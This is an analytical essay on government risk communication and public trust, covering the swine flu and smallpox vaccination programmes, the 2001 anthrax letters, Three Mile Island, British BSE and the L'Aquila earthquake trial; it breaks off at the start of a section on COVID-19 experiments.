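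Local differences support the same conclusion. Every American heard the same president, yet some small states vaccinated about 80% of their adults while other places vaccinated no more than 10%. San Antonio vaccinated nearly a third of its adults and Houston a tenth. Neustadt and Fineberg suspected that the differences came from supplies, local attitudes, the competence of health departments and whether somebody in charge believed in the threat, but admitted they had not studied this properly.

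Some effects of Ford's role are easier to trace. Private doctors gave only 15% of the vaccinations, and when Neustadt and Fineberg asked an informal sample of them about the programme, many were disgruntled and blamed "politics". Insurers worried that a president's sponsorship in an election year would make people angrier and more likely to sue, and Neustadt and Fineberg were told that the insurers took this risk very seriously. The insurance dispute was therefore partly connected to the choice of speaker. A quieter announcement might have shortened the delay, though the insurers had other good reasons to refuse.

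The evidence suggests that Ford's involvement did much to make the programme look political but less to make it fail. If a pandemic had followed, the same press conference might have become an example of presidential foresight. The lasting damage to trust is hard to measure. *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), another interview with Fineberg, records that public health lost credibility. He and Neustadt had been more cautious in 1978. They were sure that credibility had suffered among doctors, politicians and journalists, but thought the effect on the general public was probably small and noted that nobody had good information about it.

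The presence of famous scientists did not protect Ford either. Salk and Sabin, the best-known vaccine experts in the country, stood on either side of him as he spoke. That same evening CBS gave weight to unnamed CDC specialists, perhaps because reporters thought that people who spoke privately against their own director were more likely to be candid than guests of the president. Salk and Sabin had also made their names with polio, a well-understood disease whose vaccines gave lasting protection, and influenza was much less predictable. They were also free to change their minds. By November Sabin was writing in *The New York Times* that the decision to proceed in March had been justifiable, but that the "scare tactics" about 1918 had not.

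## What happens when government scientists cannot speak freely?

Government scientists often know more about a danger than anyone else who speaks about it, but they work for politicians, who can decide what they may say and when. There can be good reasons for such limits, such as keeping a suspect from learning what detectives have found or protecting an intelligence agency's informants.

In 1976 the CDC's director promoted the swine flu vaccine so energetically that Neustadt and Fineberg called him a salesman. The agency later said too little. It was nearly silent at first when someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001, and it never properly explained why health workers needed a smallpox vaccine in 2003.

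### The first anthrax patient

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that people usually catch from infected animals or their hides. It does not spread from person to person, but the inhaled form is often fatal. The letters harmed 22 people, 11 of whom had inhaled anthrax, and five died, according to *Bioterrorism*, a review for plastic surgeons.

The first patient was Robert Stevens, a 63-year-old man from Florida. Altman and Kolata's *Anthrax Missteps Offer Guide to Fight Next Bioterror Battle* describes how the doctor who examined him on 2 October recognised the disease within hours and told the local health department that he thought it was bioterrorism. Two days later, after the CDC had confirmed the diagnosis, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, spoke to reporters at the White House. Thompson was a former state governor with no scientific training.

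In the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2001), Thompson first qualified his claim, saying that from what officials knew so far, "it appears it is an isolated case". He called the case isolated five times in a few minutes, twice without qualification. PBS NewsHour's *Anthrax Case Reported in Florida* (2001), published that afternoon, quoted an unqualified version. Thompson also said there was "no evidence of terrorism". He volunteered that Stevens, who would die the next day, had drunk from a stream in North Carolina. When a reporter asked whether people could catch anthrax that way, he replied, "We don't know yet."

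"No evidence of terrorism" may have honestly described an investigation that had barely begun, but it sounded like a judgement that terrorism was unlikely. An innocent explanation was also unlikely. PBS NewsHour noted that the United States had recorded only 18 cases of inhaled anthrax in the previous century, and that the recent Texas case Thompson had mentioned as reassurance was not one of them.

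A scientist might not have done much better than Thompson that afternoon. Scott Lillibridge, a doctor who had worked at the CDC, stood beside him and told reporters that occasional anthrax cases came from wool and hides. Florida's health officials had also called the case isolated. D. A. Henderson, who became Thompson's science adviser, later told Altman and Kolata that the experts were "totally baffled", because they could not imagine a terrorist aiming airborne anthrax at one man.

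The CDC's silence afterwards is harder to defend. Julie Gerberding, then a senior official there, said the government had decided the agency should not be a centre of communication, partly because the police were investigating a crime and partly because nobody was sure what the message should be. By the time everyone realised that the CDC was "desperately needed as a spokesperson", she said, it could only react to events. Meanwhile, self-appointed experts, some with doubtful qualifications, had been answering the public's questions.

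*Spin doctors*, a hostile magazine article, claims that the White House insisted that only Thompson speak about bioterrorism. The Nation's *The Anthrax Fumble* reports that CDC officials complained that the FBI had shut them out of the investigation, and that the CDC then passed on faulty second-hand information. Whatever restrictions existed did not last. The CDC's director held a press call on 7 November (CDC, *Update on Anthrax Investigations with Drs. Jeffrey Koplan and Julie Gerberding*, 2001). Two weeks later, Thompson introduced three scientists to answer questions with him on another call (CDC, *HHS Conference Call Transcript*, 2001).

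Some of the worst mistakes happened because officials did not recognise a risk, and had little to do with who was speaking. No postal workers had fallen ill in Florida or New York, so officials did not see in time that sealed letters could endanger staff at the Brentwood sorting office in Washington. Four workers there fell ill, and two of them died. *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism* suggests that the spores in the later letters may have spread more easily through the air. Canadian military scientists had already shown that opening a contaminated envelope could release a lethal dose within seconds. One of them emailed his report to the CDC in early October, but it went unread for about three weeks. Daily press conferences by CDC scientists would not have warned the Brentwood workers of a risk the scientists themselves had not recognised.

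How all this affected trust is uncertain, because the studies closest to the question measured whether people took their medicine, not whether they trusted officials. In *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001*, Williams, Noviello and colleagues (2002) questioned 100 randomly chosen postal workers after officials had recommended antibiotics. Ninety-four obtained the pills, but only 68 started taking them, and 21 of those stopped. Their reasons included side effects and disbelief that they had been exposed. That disbelief does not necessarily show distrust of officials, because the first tests of their building had come back negative, and a worker who trusted those results could also have decided not to take the pills.

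In New Jersey, most workers started and finished their antibiotics. *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* partly credits frequent communication among postal workers, hospital staff, state officials and the CDC. But nobody varied who gave the advice, so comparing the two states cannot show how much the speaker mattered.

### From 20,000 to 10 million

The anthrax letters made other biological attacks seem more likely, and smallpox was the most frightening possibility. The World Health Organization had declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories, in Russia and the United States, were known to hold the virus, but American officials suspected that hostile governments had kept some. The vaccine worked well, but it contained a live virus that occasionally caused serious illness and could spread from a vaccinated nurse to her family or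 patients.

The Institute of Medicine's *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness* traces how the vaccination plan grew. It is a chapter in the final report of an expert committee that the CDC asked for advice on running the programme. In June 2002 a separate group, the CDC's standing advisers on vaccines, recommended vaccinating only the people who would investigate or treat the first smallpox cases. They set no number, but their chairman, John Modlin, suggested up to 20,000. He said they had been told the risk of an attack was low but not zero, and had weighed that risk, which they could not quantify, against the known risk from the vaccine.

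Less than three weeks later, *The New York Times* reported that the government was planning to vaccinate half a million people. In October the vaccine advisers raised their own recommendation to about 500,000. Modlin explained that the advisers had earlier assumed each area would send smallpox patients to a designated hospital, but hospitals did not want that role, and sick people would go to the nearest emergency department anyway. At roughly 5,100 hospitals, with 100 staff vaccinated at each, the total was about half a million.

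This reasoning makes sense, but it led to the same number that newspapers had been reporting since July. Paul Offit, the only adviser named as a dissenter, said the sense in the room was that "the course was already set". The advisers may have changed their minds for good reasons and still have felt that their answer made no difference, but outsiders had no way to know whether this was so.

President George W. Bush announced the policy on 13 December 2002. The government would offer the vaccine first to about 500,000 members of response teams, then to up to 10 million health and emergency workers, and finally to any members of the public who insisted on it. The advisers had endorsed only the first stage and had explicitly opposed offering the vaccine to the public. Bush said the government had no information that an attack was imminent. Yet the CDC, which Gerberding now directed, urged states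 to finish the first stage in about 30 days.

Vaccination began on 24 January 2003. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 civilians had received the vaccine, about 8% of the target for the first stage alone.

### A missing explanation

The Institute of Medicine committee, chaired by the University of Pennsylvania epidemiologist Brian Strom, reported in 2005. It examined how the government had explained the smallpox vaccination policy, but did not judge the policy itself, which was outside its remit. In *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, the chapter with its main conclusions, the committee found that the CDC's ability to speak authoritatively from the best available science "was severely constrained, presumably by the top levels of the executive branch".

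The committee's evidence came from testimony at its meetings, surveys of health officials and workers, interviews, press reports, an investigation by congressional auditors and the slow progress of the programme. Much of this evidence shows convincingly that those who received the plan did not understand it. Months after vaccination began, the association representing state health officials was still asking for the reasoning behind the plan. As far as the committee knew, nobody ever supplied it.

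Hospitals had to make their own guesses. The president of one large hospital system told the committee he could not justify vaccinating even a core group of 100 staff. His colleagues had worried that officials were hiding a worse threat, perhaps a weaponised form of the virus. A university health system set itself the kind of trigger that the 1976 swine flu programme lacked. It would wait until a case appeared anywhere in the world, somebody found the virus outside the two known laboratories, or the government reported a serious risk.

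The CDC's statements about its goals made things worse. When few people volunteered, it told the auditors that as few as 50,000 vaccinated people could mount an effective response, but gave no evidence for the new figure. In November 2003 Gerberding said the agency had never had a vaccination programme, only a preparedness programme, although the programme's official title was the National Smallpox Vaccination Program.

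The claim that somebody above the CDC was restraining it has weaker support. The committee had not traced an order to anyone, as its use of "presumably" shows, and the summary of the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) refers to "unknown external influences". The committee also allowed that the CDC might never have received the intelligence itself, in which case it would have had no explanation to give, but could have looked to outsiders as if it had been forbidden to give one.

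Gerberding denied the charge. CIDRAP News's *IOM says poor communication hurt CDC smallpox efforts* (2005) quotes her as saying that the CDC's scientific voice had not been constrained "in any way" and that the policy rested on the best scientific advice. Although she knew far more than the committee about the agency's dealings with the White House, a serving director would probably have denied the charge whether or not it was true, so her denial is weak evidence against it. Her claim about scientific advice is also hard to reconcile with the later stages of the plan, which the CDC's own advisers had not supported.

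### Why so few people volunteered

The committee thought that poor explanation led to scepticism, and scepticism to low participation. Two surveys in late 2002 support this. Among health workers, mostly in emergency departments, 61% of 1,165 people in one survey and 73% of 1,701 in the other said they were willing to have the vaccine. They seem to have changed their minds later. But they answered before any clinic had opened, and saying yes on a questionnaire is easier than getting vaccinated.

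Heart complications are the most obvious rival explanation. In late March 2003 three people, two of them civilians, died of heart attacks after vaccination. Later analysis found no more heart attacks than expected by chance, but doctors had also begun to see inflammation of the heart, which the vaccine probably caused. Civilian vaccinations fell from between 3,000 and 5,000 a week to fewer than 1,500, and to a few hundred by the end of April.

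This explains the collapse much better than it explains the slow start. Vaccinating 500,000 people in 30 days would have required nearly 117,000 vaccinations a week. Even before the deaths, the program reached about 4% of that in its best weeks. Some of the shortfall arose because states were still finishing their plans and the CDC's data system was not ready for the first three weeks.

Compensation was another problem from the beginning. A nurse who fell ill after volunteering might lose wages and have no clear way to recover them. The Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Injury Compensation* describes this as a major obstacle and a frequently cited reason for the lack of volunteers. Bush signed a compensation law on 30 April, but the number of vaccinations never recovered. This is weak evidence that money was not the main issue, because the heart cases had already frightened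 people by then, and the government did not publish its list of qualifying injuries until August.

The invasion of Iraq began on 19 March. War with a country suspected of holding smallpox may have made the vaccine more attractive to some people, but it also tied a health programme to the most divisive political question of the day. Officials at times denied any link, but Gerberding had explained the larger vaccination target in October 2002 by saying that the United States was considering war and that "the context has changed a bit". On the day vaccination began, a California newspaper reported in a headline that a nursing union had called the programme "political", the word doctors had used in 1976.

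Once the main fighting was over and no smallpox had appeared, there was even less reason to volunteer. American inspectors reported in September that they had found no sign of the virus in Iraq. Federal officials neither repeated nor revised their assessment of the threat. In July 2004, Henderson finally said publicly that emergency workers no longer needed the vaccine, because the country now had enough to vaccinate everyone after an attack and many cities were better prepared. This was a good public health argument, and it revealed no secrets.

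These causes are hard to separate from the missing explanation. Health workers accept risks every day when they see a reason to, so a few cases of heart inflammation would have mattered less to people who understood why they needed the vaccine. Kris Ehresmann, who ran Minnesota's programme, told CIDRAP News that the CDC had not clearly explained why vaccination was important while stressing every reason to avoid it. She thought this combination put people off, though she did not think it was wrong to mention the risks.

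The armed forces vaccinated more than 760,000 people over roughly the same period. This shows that the country had enough vaccine and could deliver it quickly, but it is weak evidence about trust, because designated troops had no choice.

The committee's causal claim rests on testimony, surveys of health workers and low uptake. There was no controlled comparison, because every hospital dealt with the same CDC and no similar group received a full explanation. Part of the argument is also circular. The committee treated refusals as a sign that trust in the CDC had suffered, then used the loss of trust to explain the refusals. The silence probably reduced participation, especially in the first two months, but nobody can say by how much.

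A CDC free to speak might not have persuaded more people to get vaccinated. Its scientists might have told hospitals, as the vaccine advisers had said in June 2002, that the risk of an attack was low and that vaccinating a small number of staff would be enough. Participation might then have been even lower, but health workers would have had better reason to trust the agency. Low uptake means that a programme missed its target, but it is a poor measure of whether the people running it were honest about the danger.

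### Secrecy and silence

The committee accepted that a programme based on intelligence would involve classified information, and that the CDC might be unable to reveal what it knew. But it criticised constraints that nobody acknowledged or explained. When national security limits what the CDC can say, the committee wrote, "that fact should be made explicit and public".

Much of what hospitals wanted to know was not obviously secret. Officials could have explained why 500,000 people needed the vaccine and 20,000 were not enough, or why the first stage had to take 30 days when no attack was imminent, without revealing the evidence that a particular country possessed the virus. They could also have said how sure they were. In 2004 a Senate committee found that the intelligence about smallpox in Iraq had been weak. The Institute of Medicine's committee criticized officials for never telling the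 people who were supposed to take the vaccine how uncertain the evidence was, not for relying on evidence that turned out to be poor.

Strom made the same distinction more bluntly when he presented the report. In HealthDay's *Smallpox Vaccination Program Fell Short* (2005), he says that if officials had given national security as the reason for their numbers, "that would have been acceptable". He also accepted that policy must sometimes overrule science, as long as the CDC is allowed to say when that has happened. A listener would then know that the CDC's scientists had made a judgement about the risk and that the president had made a policy decision that went further, for reasons he could not fully disclose.

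The arithmetic used for warnings can also estimate the harm done when an agency does not disclose limits on what it can say. In an invented example, a health agency that can speak freely endorses 80% of sound programmes and 10% of unsound ones, so its endorsement is eight times as likely when a programme is sound. An agency under orders endorses everything, so its endorsement is no evidence that a programme is sound. A listener who thinks the agency is equally likely to be free or under orders should expect it to endorse 90% of sound programmes and 55% of unsound ones, a ratio of only about 1.6. Suspicion of a gag therefore removes most of the value of the agency's endorsement as evidence, even if no gag exists.

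The damage can also spread to subjects that were never restricted. The CDC seems to have been open about the vaccine's side effects, but a nurse who suspected that it was hiding something about the threat could reasonably wonder about the side effects too. If the agency had said which questions it could not answer, she could have limited her doubts to those.

Saying that the CDC is not allowed to discuss the threat could alarm people, and might reveal to an enemy that the government has learned something. But silence did not prevent alarm in 2003. It led people at one hospital system to imagine a weaponised virus, and other health workers to conclude that there was no good reason for the vaccine.

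## What do a reactor accident, a cattle disease and an earthquake show?

The swine flu and smallpox programmes prepared Americans for epidemics that never came. Authorities can also make the opposite mistake and tell people they are safe when they are not. Like a false alarm, false reassurance may be reasonable on the evidence available at the time. But it can do more harm to those who believe it, because they may skip precautions they would otherwise have taken.

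Critics accused officials of false reassurance after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, after mad cow disease spread through British herds from 1986, and after an earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. The people who spoke to the public had different interests and handled uncertainty differently, and not all of them lost its trust.

A reassurance, like a warning, is more informative if the speaker does not always give it. Suppose again that 5% of reported hazards are serious. If a company reassures the public in 95% of harmless cases and 80% of serious ones (invented figures, as before), listeners should lower their estimate of the chance that a hazard is serious only to about 4%. If an inspector reassures them in 90% of harmless cases but only 10% of serious ones, they can lower it to about 0.6%.

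### A company loses the state's trust

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and cooling water began to escape from one of the reactors. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system was getting too full, and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted, although nobody realised this at the time.

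J. Samuel Walker's history of the accident, *Three Mile Island*, describes what the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), told the public that day. Its public affairs staff worked in another city and knew very little. They first announced a malfunction that would put the plant out of service for about a week. In a second statement, they said that nobody had recorded significant levels of radiation and that the company expected none outside the plant. But instruments inside the reactor's containment building had already detected extremely high levels. The next day, an executive at Met Ed's parent company complained that the statement had substantially played down the accident.

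Late that morning the state's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, told reporters that everything was under control and there was no danger to the public. The state's only nuclear engineer, William Dornsife, then told them that Met Ed had found radioactive iodine in a nearby town. Officials at company headquarters were still denying that any radiation had left the site. Dornsife's information was also wrong, but the state soon measured slightly raised radiation as far away as Harrisburg, its capital.

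Scranton demanded an explanation, and Met Ed sent Jack Herbein, a vice-president and engineer. State officials were angry that the company had released steam without telling them, because they thought the steam had caused the radiation. Herbein called the release normal ventilation. The steam was clean, and the radiation came from gases leaking out of another building, but Herbein either did not know this or did not explain it well. The governor's press secretary later said that the state had virtually nothing to do with Met Ed from then on. The company lost the state's trust partly because officials wrongly believed it had released radioactive steam. After a morning of bland statements that turned out to be wrong, they were no longer inclined to believe its engineer.

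Scranton did better at his second press conference, where he admitted that the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe.

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also gave conflicting information. On Wednesday it announced that there was no sign of radiation outside the site, at about the time someone detected it. On Friday its headquarters staff responded to a high radiation reading by recommending an evacuation, which the governor, Richard Thornburgh, considered an overreaction. But the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then told him, "We really don't know what is going on."

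Thornburgh advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to leave. About 3,500 of them did, but roughly 144,000 people living within fifteen miles left at some point during the crisis.

### Harold Denton as the single technical speaker

President Jimmy Carter asked the NRC to send its best expert to the plant. It sent Harold Denton, a senior engineer, and the White House decided that he would be the only source of information about the reactor's condition. Denton had taken part in only one press briefing before. Neither Carter nor Thornburgh knew that he had strongly supported the evacuation recommendation earlier that day.

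On the same afternoon, two NRC officials at headquarters told reporters that a meltdown was possible, though unlikely. A news agency quickly reported the possibility, and calls overwhelmed the NRC's press office. That evening Denton told reporters that this was the most serious accident in the history of the reactor programme, that nobody had dealt with such extensive fuel damage before, and that the chances of a meltdown were very remote. His listeners reacted very differently, including a *Boston Globe* reporter who remarked that he was rarely inclined to believe a government official. Thornburgh and his staff were suspicious of Denton at first but came to rely on him after a single meeting. Denton gained trust about as quickly as Met Ed lost it, which seems not to fit Slovic's claim that trust is much easier to destroy than to create.

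Denton and Herbein both knew a great deal about reactors, but Denton was also willing to say how bad things were, which made his reassurance about a meltdown more credible. He had less to lose than Herbein, whose company, Met Ed, owned the reactor. But he still had some stake, because his agency, the NRC, had licensed the plant. When Hendrie complained about Met Ed's thin technical staff, Thornburgh asked him what that implied about the NRC's licensing.

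Local people also liked Denton's manner. One resident said he looked like an ordinary guy, unlike the "know-it-all snobs" at Met Ed. Some people wore T-shirts thanking him, and a class of six- and seven-year-olds wrote to thank him for saving hundreds of lives.

The arrangement also kept the risk judgement apart from the policy decision, because Denton estimated the danger and Thornburgh decided whether anyone should leave.

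But a single speaker could not settle a disagreement among experts, as the NRC discovered over the weekend. A large bubble of hydrogen had formed at the top of the reactor vessel. Experts at headquarters feared that radiation was splitting the cooling water and adding oxygen to the bubble, which might then burn or explode. On Saturday Hendrie mentioned his concern at a press conference, which caused a burst of panic in Pennsylvania. By Sunday morning headquarters staff had estimated that the bubble was already 5% oxygen, enough to burn. Denton's deputy at the plant, Victor Stello, insisted that any oxygen would recombine with the hydrogen to form water. By late afternoon the experts agreed that Stello was right.

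If the NRC had managed to silence everyone except Denton, it would have prevented a false alarm, but it would also have hidden a real danger had Stello been wrong. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, also found that officials had told other potential sources not to give out information, which reduced confusion but made it harder for journalists to check what they heard.

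Denton was not completely open either. On Monday he told reporters that the earlier estimate of oxygen had been "very, very conservative", but did not say that the NRC's experts had agreed an explosion was impossible. Walker attributes this to Denton's caution about the state of the plant and his reluctance to discuss the NRC's mistakes. Kemeny's commission criticised the NRC for being slow to confirm the good news. Denton was the most trusted man in Pennsylvania, and leaving out a correction that would have embarrassed the NRC seems not to have hurt his popularity.

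His credibility did little to help the NRC. Transcripts of its private meetings soon became public, and Senator Patrick Leahy wrote that they revealed an "insidious attempt to withhold some information". *Risk cognition and the public* followed attitudes over three years and found that most respondents thought the public was continuing to lose trust in government and utilities. Support for building more nuclear plants also fell, from 69% in a July 1977 poll to 46% just after the accident. But that question was about a technology, so the answers cannot show which speakers people believed.

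### Should Carter have stayed away?

Carter visited the plant on Sunday 1 April, before the experts had resolved their disagreement. People who thought Ford should have stayed out of the swine flu announcement might have expected the visit to go badly. Carter's motives were also partly political. His adviser Stuart Eizenstat had written that a visit would show leadership and that the administration appeared indifferent.

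The visit was still popular. Thornburgh, a Republican, thanked Carter for his courage and concern. A local Republican congressman who often criticised the administration also praised the president. The mayor of nearby Middletown called the visit "a shot in the arm", because people felt Carter would not have come if things had been really bad.

The mayor's explanation also shows why the visit was risky. People reasonably treated Carter's presence as evidence about the reactor, because a president can get the best available advice and would probably not tour a plant that was about to explode. But Denton had just told Carter that his two main experts disagreed about the bubble. That same day, the other four NRC commissioners informally agreed to recommend evacuating everyone within two miles, and they dropped the idea only when Hendrie told them that the bubble was harmless. The visit therefore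 reassured people more than the evidence at the time justified. If the bubble had exploded a few days later, people might have remembered the visit as a publicity stunt.

Carter was careful about what he said. His staff had warned him not to suggest that the danger was over or predict what would happen. He praised local people for staying calm and told them that the governor might still ask them to take action. He left the technical explanations to Denton and the decision about evacuation to Thornburgh.

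Unlike Ford, who asked the whole country to be vaccinated, Carter visited people who were already frightened, asked very little of them and appeared to share their risk. His visit is a good counterexample to the rule that presidents should stay away from uncertain dangers. It is weaker evidence against the narrower rule that a president should not personally deliver the risk judgement, because Carter mostly avoided doing so. The evidence that the visit worked is mostly praise from local leaders and residents, and nobody can say how worried people would have been without it.

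### Who should speak at the next accident?

Kemeny's commission found no systematic attempt at a cover-up. It concluded that Met Ed had tried to minimise the accident on the first day despite substantial evidence that it was serious, and that the NRC was later the source of exaggerated stories. Some official sources had been confused themselves. Reporters often lacked the scientific background to understand what they heard, and the officials who understood the reactor often spoke in jargon. The commission also noted that officials never fully revealed the estimated damage to the core.

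The President's Commission found that Met Ed lost its credibility with officials and the media in the first three days, partly because it was slow to confirm pessimistic news. Yet the Commission recommended that in any future accident the utility should be the main source of information about the plant, with the NRC in a supporting role. It reasoned that the utility has to manage the accident and should therefore also explain it.

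This recommendation has a practical advantage because a company knows about an accident first, whereas Denton did not reach the plant until the third day. But the company still has a motive to play the accident down, so the regulator's supporting role is important because it gives journalists someone else to ask.

### British beef

In 1986 British vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). Officials thought it would probably behave like scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for centuries without known harm to people. The agriculture ministry was responsible for food safety, but it also looked after the interests of farmers, who stood to lose a great deal if people stopped eating beef.

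Ministers relied heavily on scientific advice. In 1989 an expert working party led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood judged that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers used the reassurance far more than the warning. In May 1990, soon after a pet cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

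The gesture suggested that Gummer believed what he was saying. But people had more reason to doubt that anyone yet knew the answer than to doubt his sincerity, and his confidence could not settle that. His daughter's good health afterwards would not have proved much either, because diseases of this kind can take years or decades to appear.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that BSE had probably passed to humans as a new variant of the fatal brain disease CJD. The government does not seem to have withheld this discovery. In his *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report* (2000), the next government's agriculture minister quoted the official inquiry's conclusion that scientists had identified the probable link as early as was reasonably possible. But Dorrell's announcement contradicted years of assurances that beef was safe.

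The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, concluded that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk to humans was remote. The government had been so preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction that it ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry called a mistake. In 1996 the public "felt that they had been betrayed". The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reported that the government had appeared to "sedate" people. Its headline is consistent with the inquiry's conclusion, since officials can mislead people without lying.

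The BSE Inquiry found that the government had not concealed the growing evidence that BSE might behave differently from scrapie. But the government never told the public that the perceived likelihood of human infection had changed. Although people could have read about the infected cat in a newspaper, they had no way of knowing how much it worried the experts.

Reassurance may also have increased the danger. The main protection for consumers was a ban on using the cattle organs most likely to carry infection. According to the inquiry, nobody had explained the possible risk to the people who had to carry out and enforce such precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who had heard repeatedly that beef was safe had little reason to take care to remove every piece of spinal cord. One MP stressed the inquiry's findings of significant failures in enforcement, which the inquiry said a political preference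 for deregulation had made worse (Hansard, 2001).

Fewer than 200 people in Britain have died of the new disease, so the risk to any one person who ate beef turned out to be small. But ministers could not have known this in 1990, so it does not justify their certainty. They could have said that their advisers thought the danger was remote, but that nobody could yet rule it out, which was why they had banned certain organs. Some people might have given up beef. But the 1996 announcement would then have looked like an unlikely possibility coming true, and people would have had less reason to feel betrayed.

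Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* notes that the government constantly sought expert advice and that scientists bore much of the public blame for a decade. The inquiry, by contrast, named eight former ministers and nearly 30 senior civil servants. Ministers had used experts' credibility to reassure the public, as Ford had by appearing beside Salk and Sabin, so the experts' reputations also suffered when the reassurance failed.

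How much trust the public lost is less certain. The inquiry concluded that BSE had damaged confidence in government statements about risk, and BBC News (2001) reported that the government said confidence in food safety had plummeted. But a Labour government was describing the record of its Conservative predecessors, and neither statement is a measurement. British trust in biotechnology's risk managers also rose after 1999, which is a reason to doubt that the damage spread everywhere or was permanent.

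The inquiry advised taking reasonable precautions and being open about risks even when harm to humans seems unlikely, according to the Health Foundation's summary. By the time the inquiry reported, Britain had a new food agency outside the agriculture ministry. This removed one conflict of interest, because the agency did not also have to promote farming. Its chairman promised never again to withhold vital information on food safety, Just Food reported, and added that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so". Researchers have since tested in experiments whether people trust a speaker more for admitting uncertainty.

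### L'Aquila and the scientists' silence

By the end of March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila for months. On 31 March a panel of experts called the Major Risks Commission met in the city to assess the danger. Six days later, at 3.32 in the morning, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014) reports that 65,000 people lost their homes.

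Around the time of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told the public not to worry. He said that scientists regarded the tremors as a favourable sign because they were discharging energy. This is wrong, because an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases nearly 3,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so a few small tremors cannot use up the energy of a large one. Most series of small tremors do end without a disaster, and De Bernardinis could truthfully have said that a large earthquake was unlikely. People could then have decided for themselves whether to sleep in an old stone house.

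The scientists did not publicly correct him. Prosecutors charged six of them along with De Bernardinis. The case was about what the public had been led to believe, though foreign commentators often described it as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports the prosecutors' claim that De Bernardinis's statements had persuaded people to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake.

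In October 2012 the trial court found all seven guilty of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. According to Physics World, the judge, Marco Billi, thought the experts had consciously and uncritically taken part in a "media operation" ordered by the head of civil protection, Guido Bertolaso. On this view, the scientists shared responsibility for the message even though an official had delivered it.

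At the 2014 appeal, the lawyers argued about whose job it had been to inform the public. *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* quotes a defence lawyer who challenged anyone to find a reassuring word in the minutes of the meeting. Another said that communicating with the public was the job of De Bernardinis and two local politicians who had attended. The prosecutor replied that the scientists were not "four mates in a bar".

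The appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, the court cleared him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13. It may have found stronger evidence in some cases than in others that his words had affected what the victim did. The prosecutor complained that the ruling put all the blame on De Bernardinis and the civil protection department.

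INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* reports that in November 2015 Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld the appeal court's finding that no crime existed for the six scientists. One of the defendants had led INGV, a geophysics institute. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) confirms that De Bernardinis's conviction stood. In law, therefore, the official who gave the reassurance was responsible for it, and the experts were not.

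The scientists may still have been wrong to stay silent. A criminal court decides whether somebody committed a crime, which is a much harder test than whether they should have spoken up. De Bernardinis had presented his reassurance as the view of scientists, and residents could not tell that the experts had said something different in their meeting. The scientists could have corrected him with one short statement, and hardly anyone else had the standing to do it.

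Under the trial court's approach, however, experts could go to prison because of what an official says after hearing their advice. Some would therefore refuse to advise, and others would warn about every tremor to protect themselves. A more sensible approach would be to agree before the meeting who will speak to the public, and to let the experts publish their own summary.

### The speakers compared

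| Speaker | What they stood to lose | What they said about uncertainty | What happened to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met Ed, 1979 | Its reactor and reputation | Played it down | State officials stopped relying on it within a day |
| Harold Denton, 1979 | His agency's reputation | Admitted most of it | Local people admired him, but the NRC faced heavy criticism |
| British ministers, 1986–96 | Beef sales and farmers' support | Rarely mentioned it | The inquiry said the public felt betrayed |
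| Bernardo De Bernardinis, 2009 | Public calm | Claimed that scientists saw no danger | Criminal conviction, but no clear measure of trust |

Three cases cannot prove that candour wins trust, although the table seems to favour candid speakers with little to lose. People remember these cases because something went badly wrong. Officials often reassure the public about food, tremors and minor leaks, and nobody holds an inquiry when they turn out to be right. The cases therefore cannot show how often reassurance fails, or whether a more candid speaker would usually have kept the public's trust.

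These cases also don't let us separate the speaker's effect on trust from the outcome's. Denton arrived when the reactor was already fairly stable, and he had better news to report almost every day. Federal experts estimated that the radiation released would cause less than one cancer death among everyone living within fifty miles. Gummer and De Bernardinis reassured people about dangers that later killed some of them. If the core had melted through the floor on the Sunday of Carter's visit, people might have held Denton's calm manner against him.

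## Does a politician's presence raise or lower trust?

An experiment can separate a speaker's effect on trust from the effect of how events turned out, which the history of an accident such as Three Mile Island cannot do. Researchers show people the same message, randomly choose whose name to put on it, and compare the answers.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a good opportunity for such experiments because many governments were asking people to do the same things at the same time. But the researchers measured different outcomes. Some asked how far people trusted a speaker or supported a policy, others asked what people intended to do, and very few checked what they actually did. Whether someone says she trusts a doctor may not predict whether she keeps her appointment.

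### One plan from four proposers

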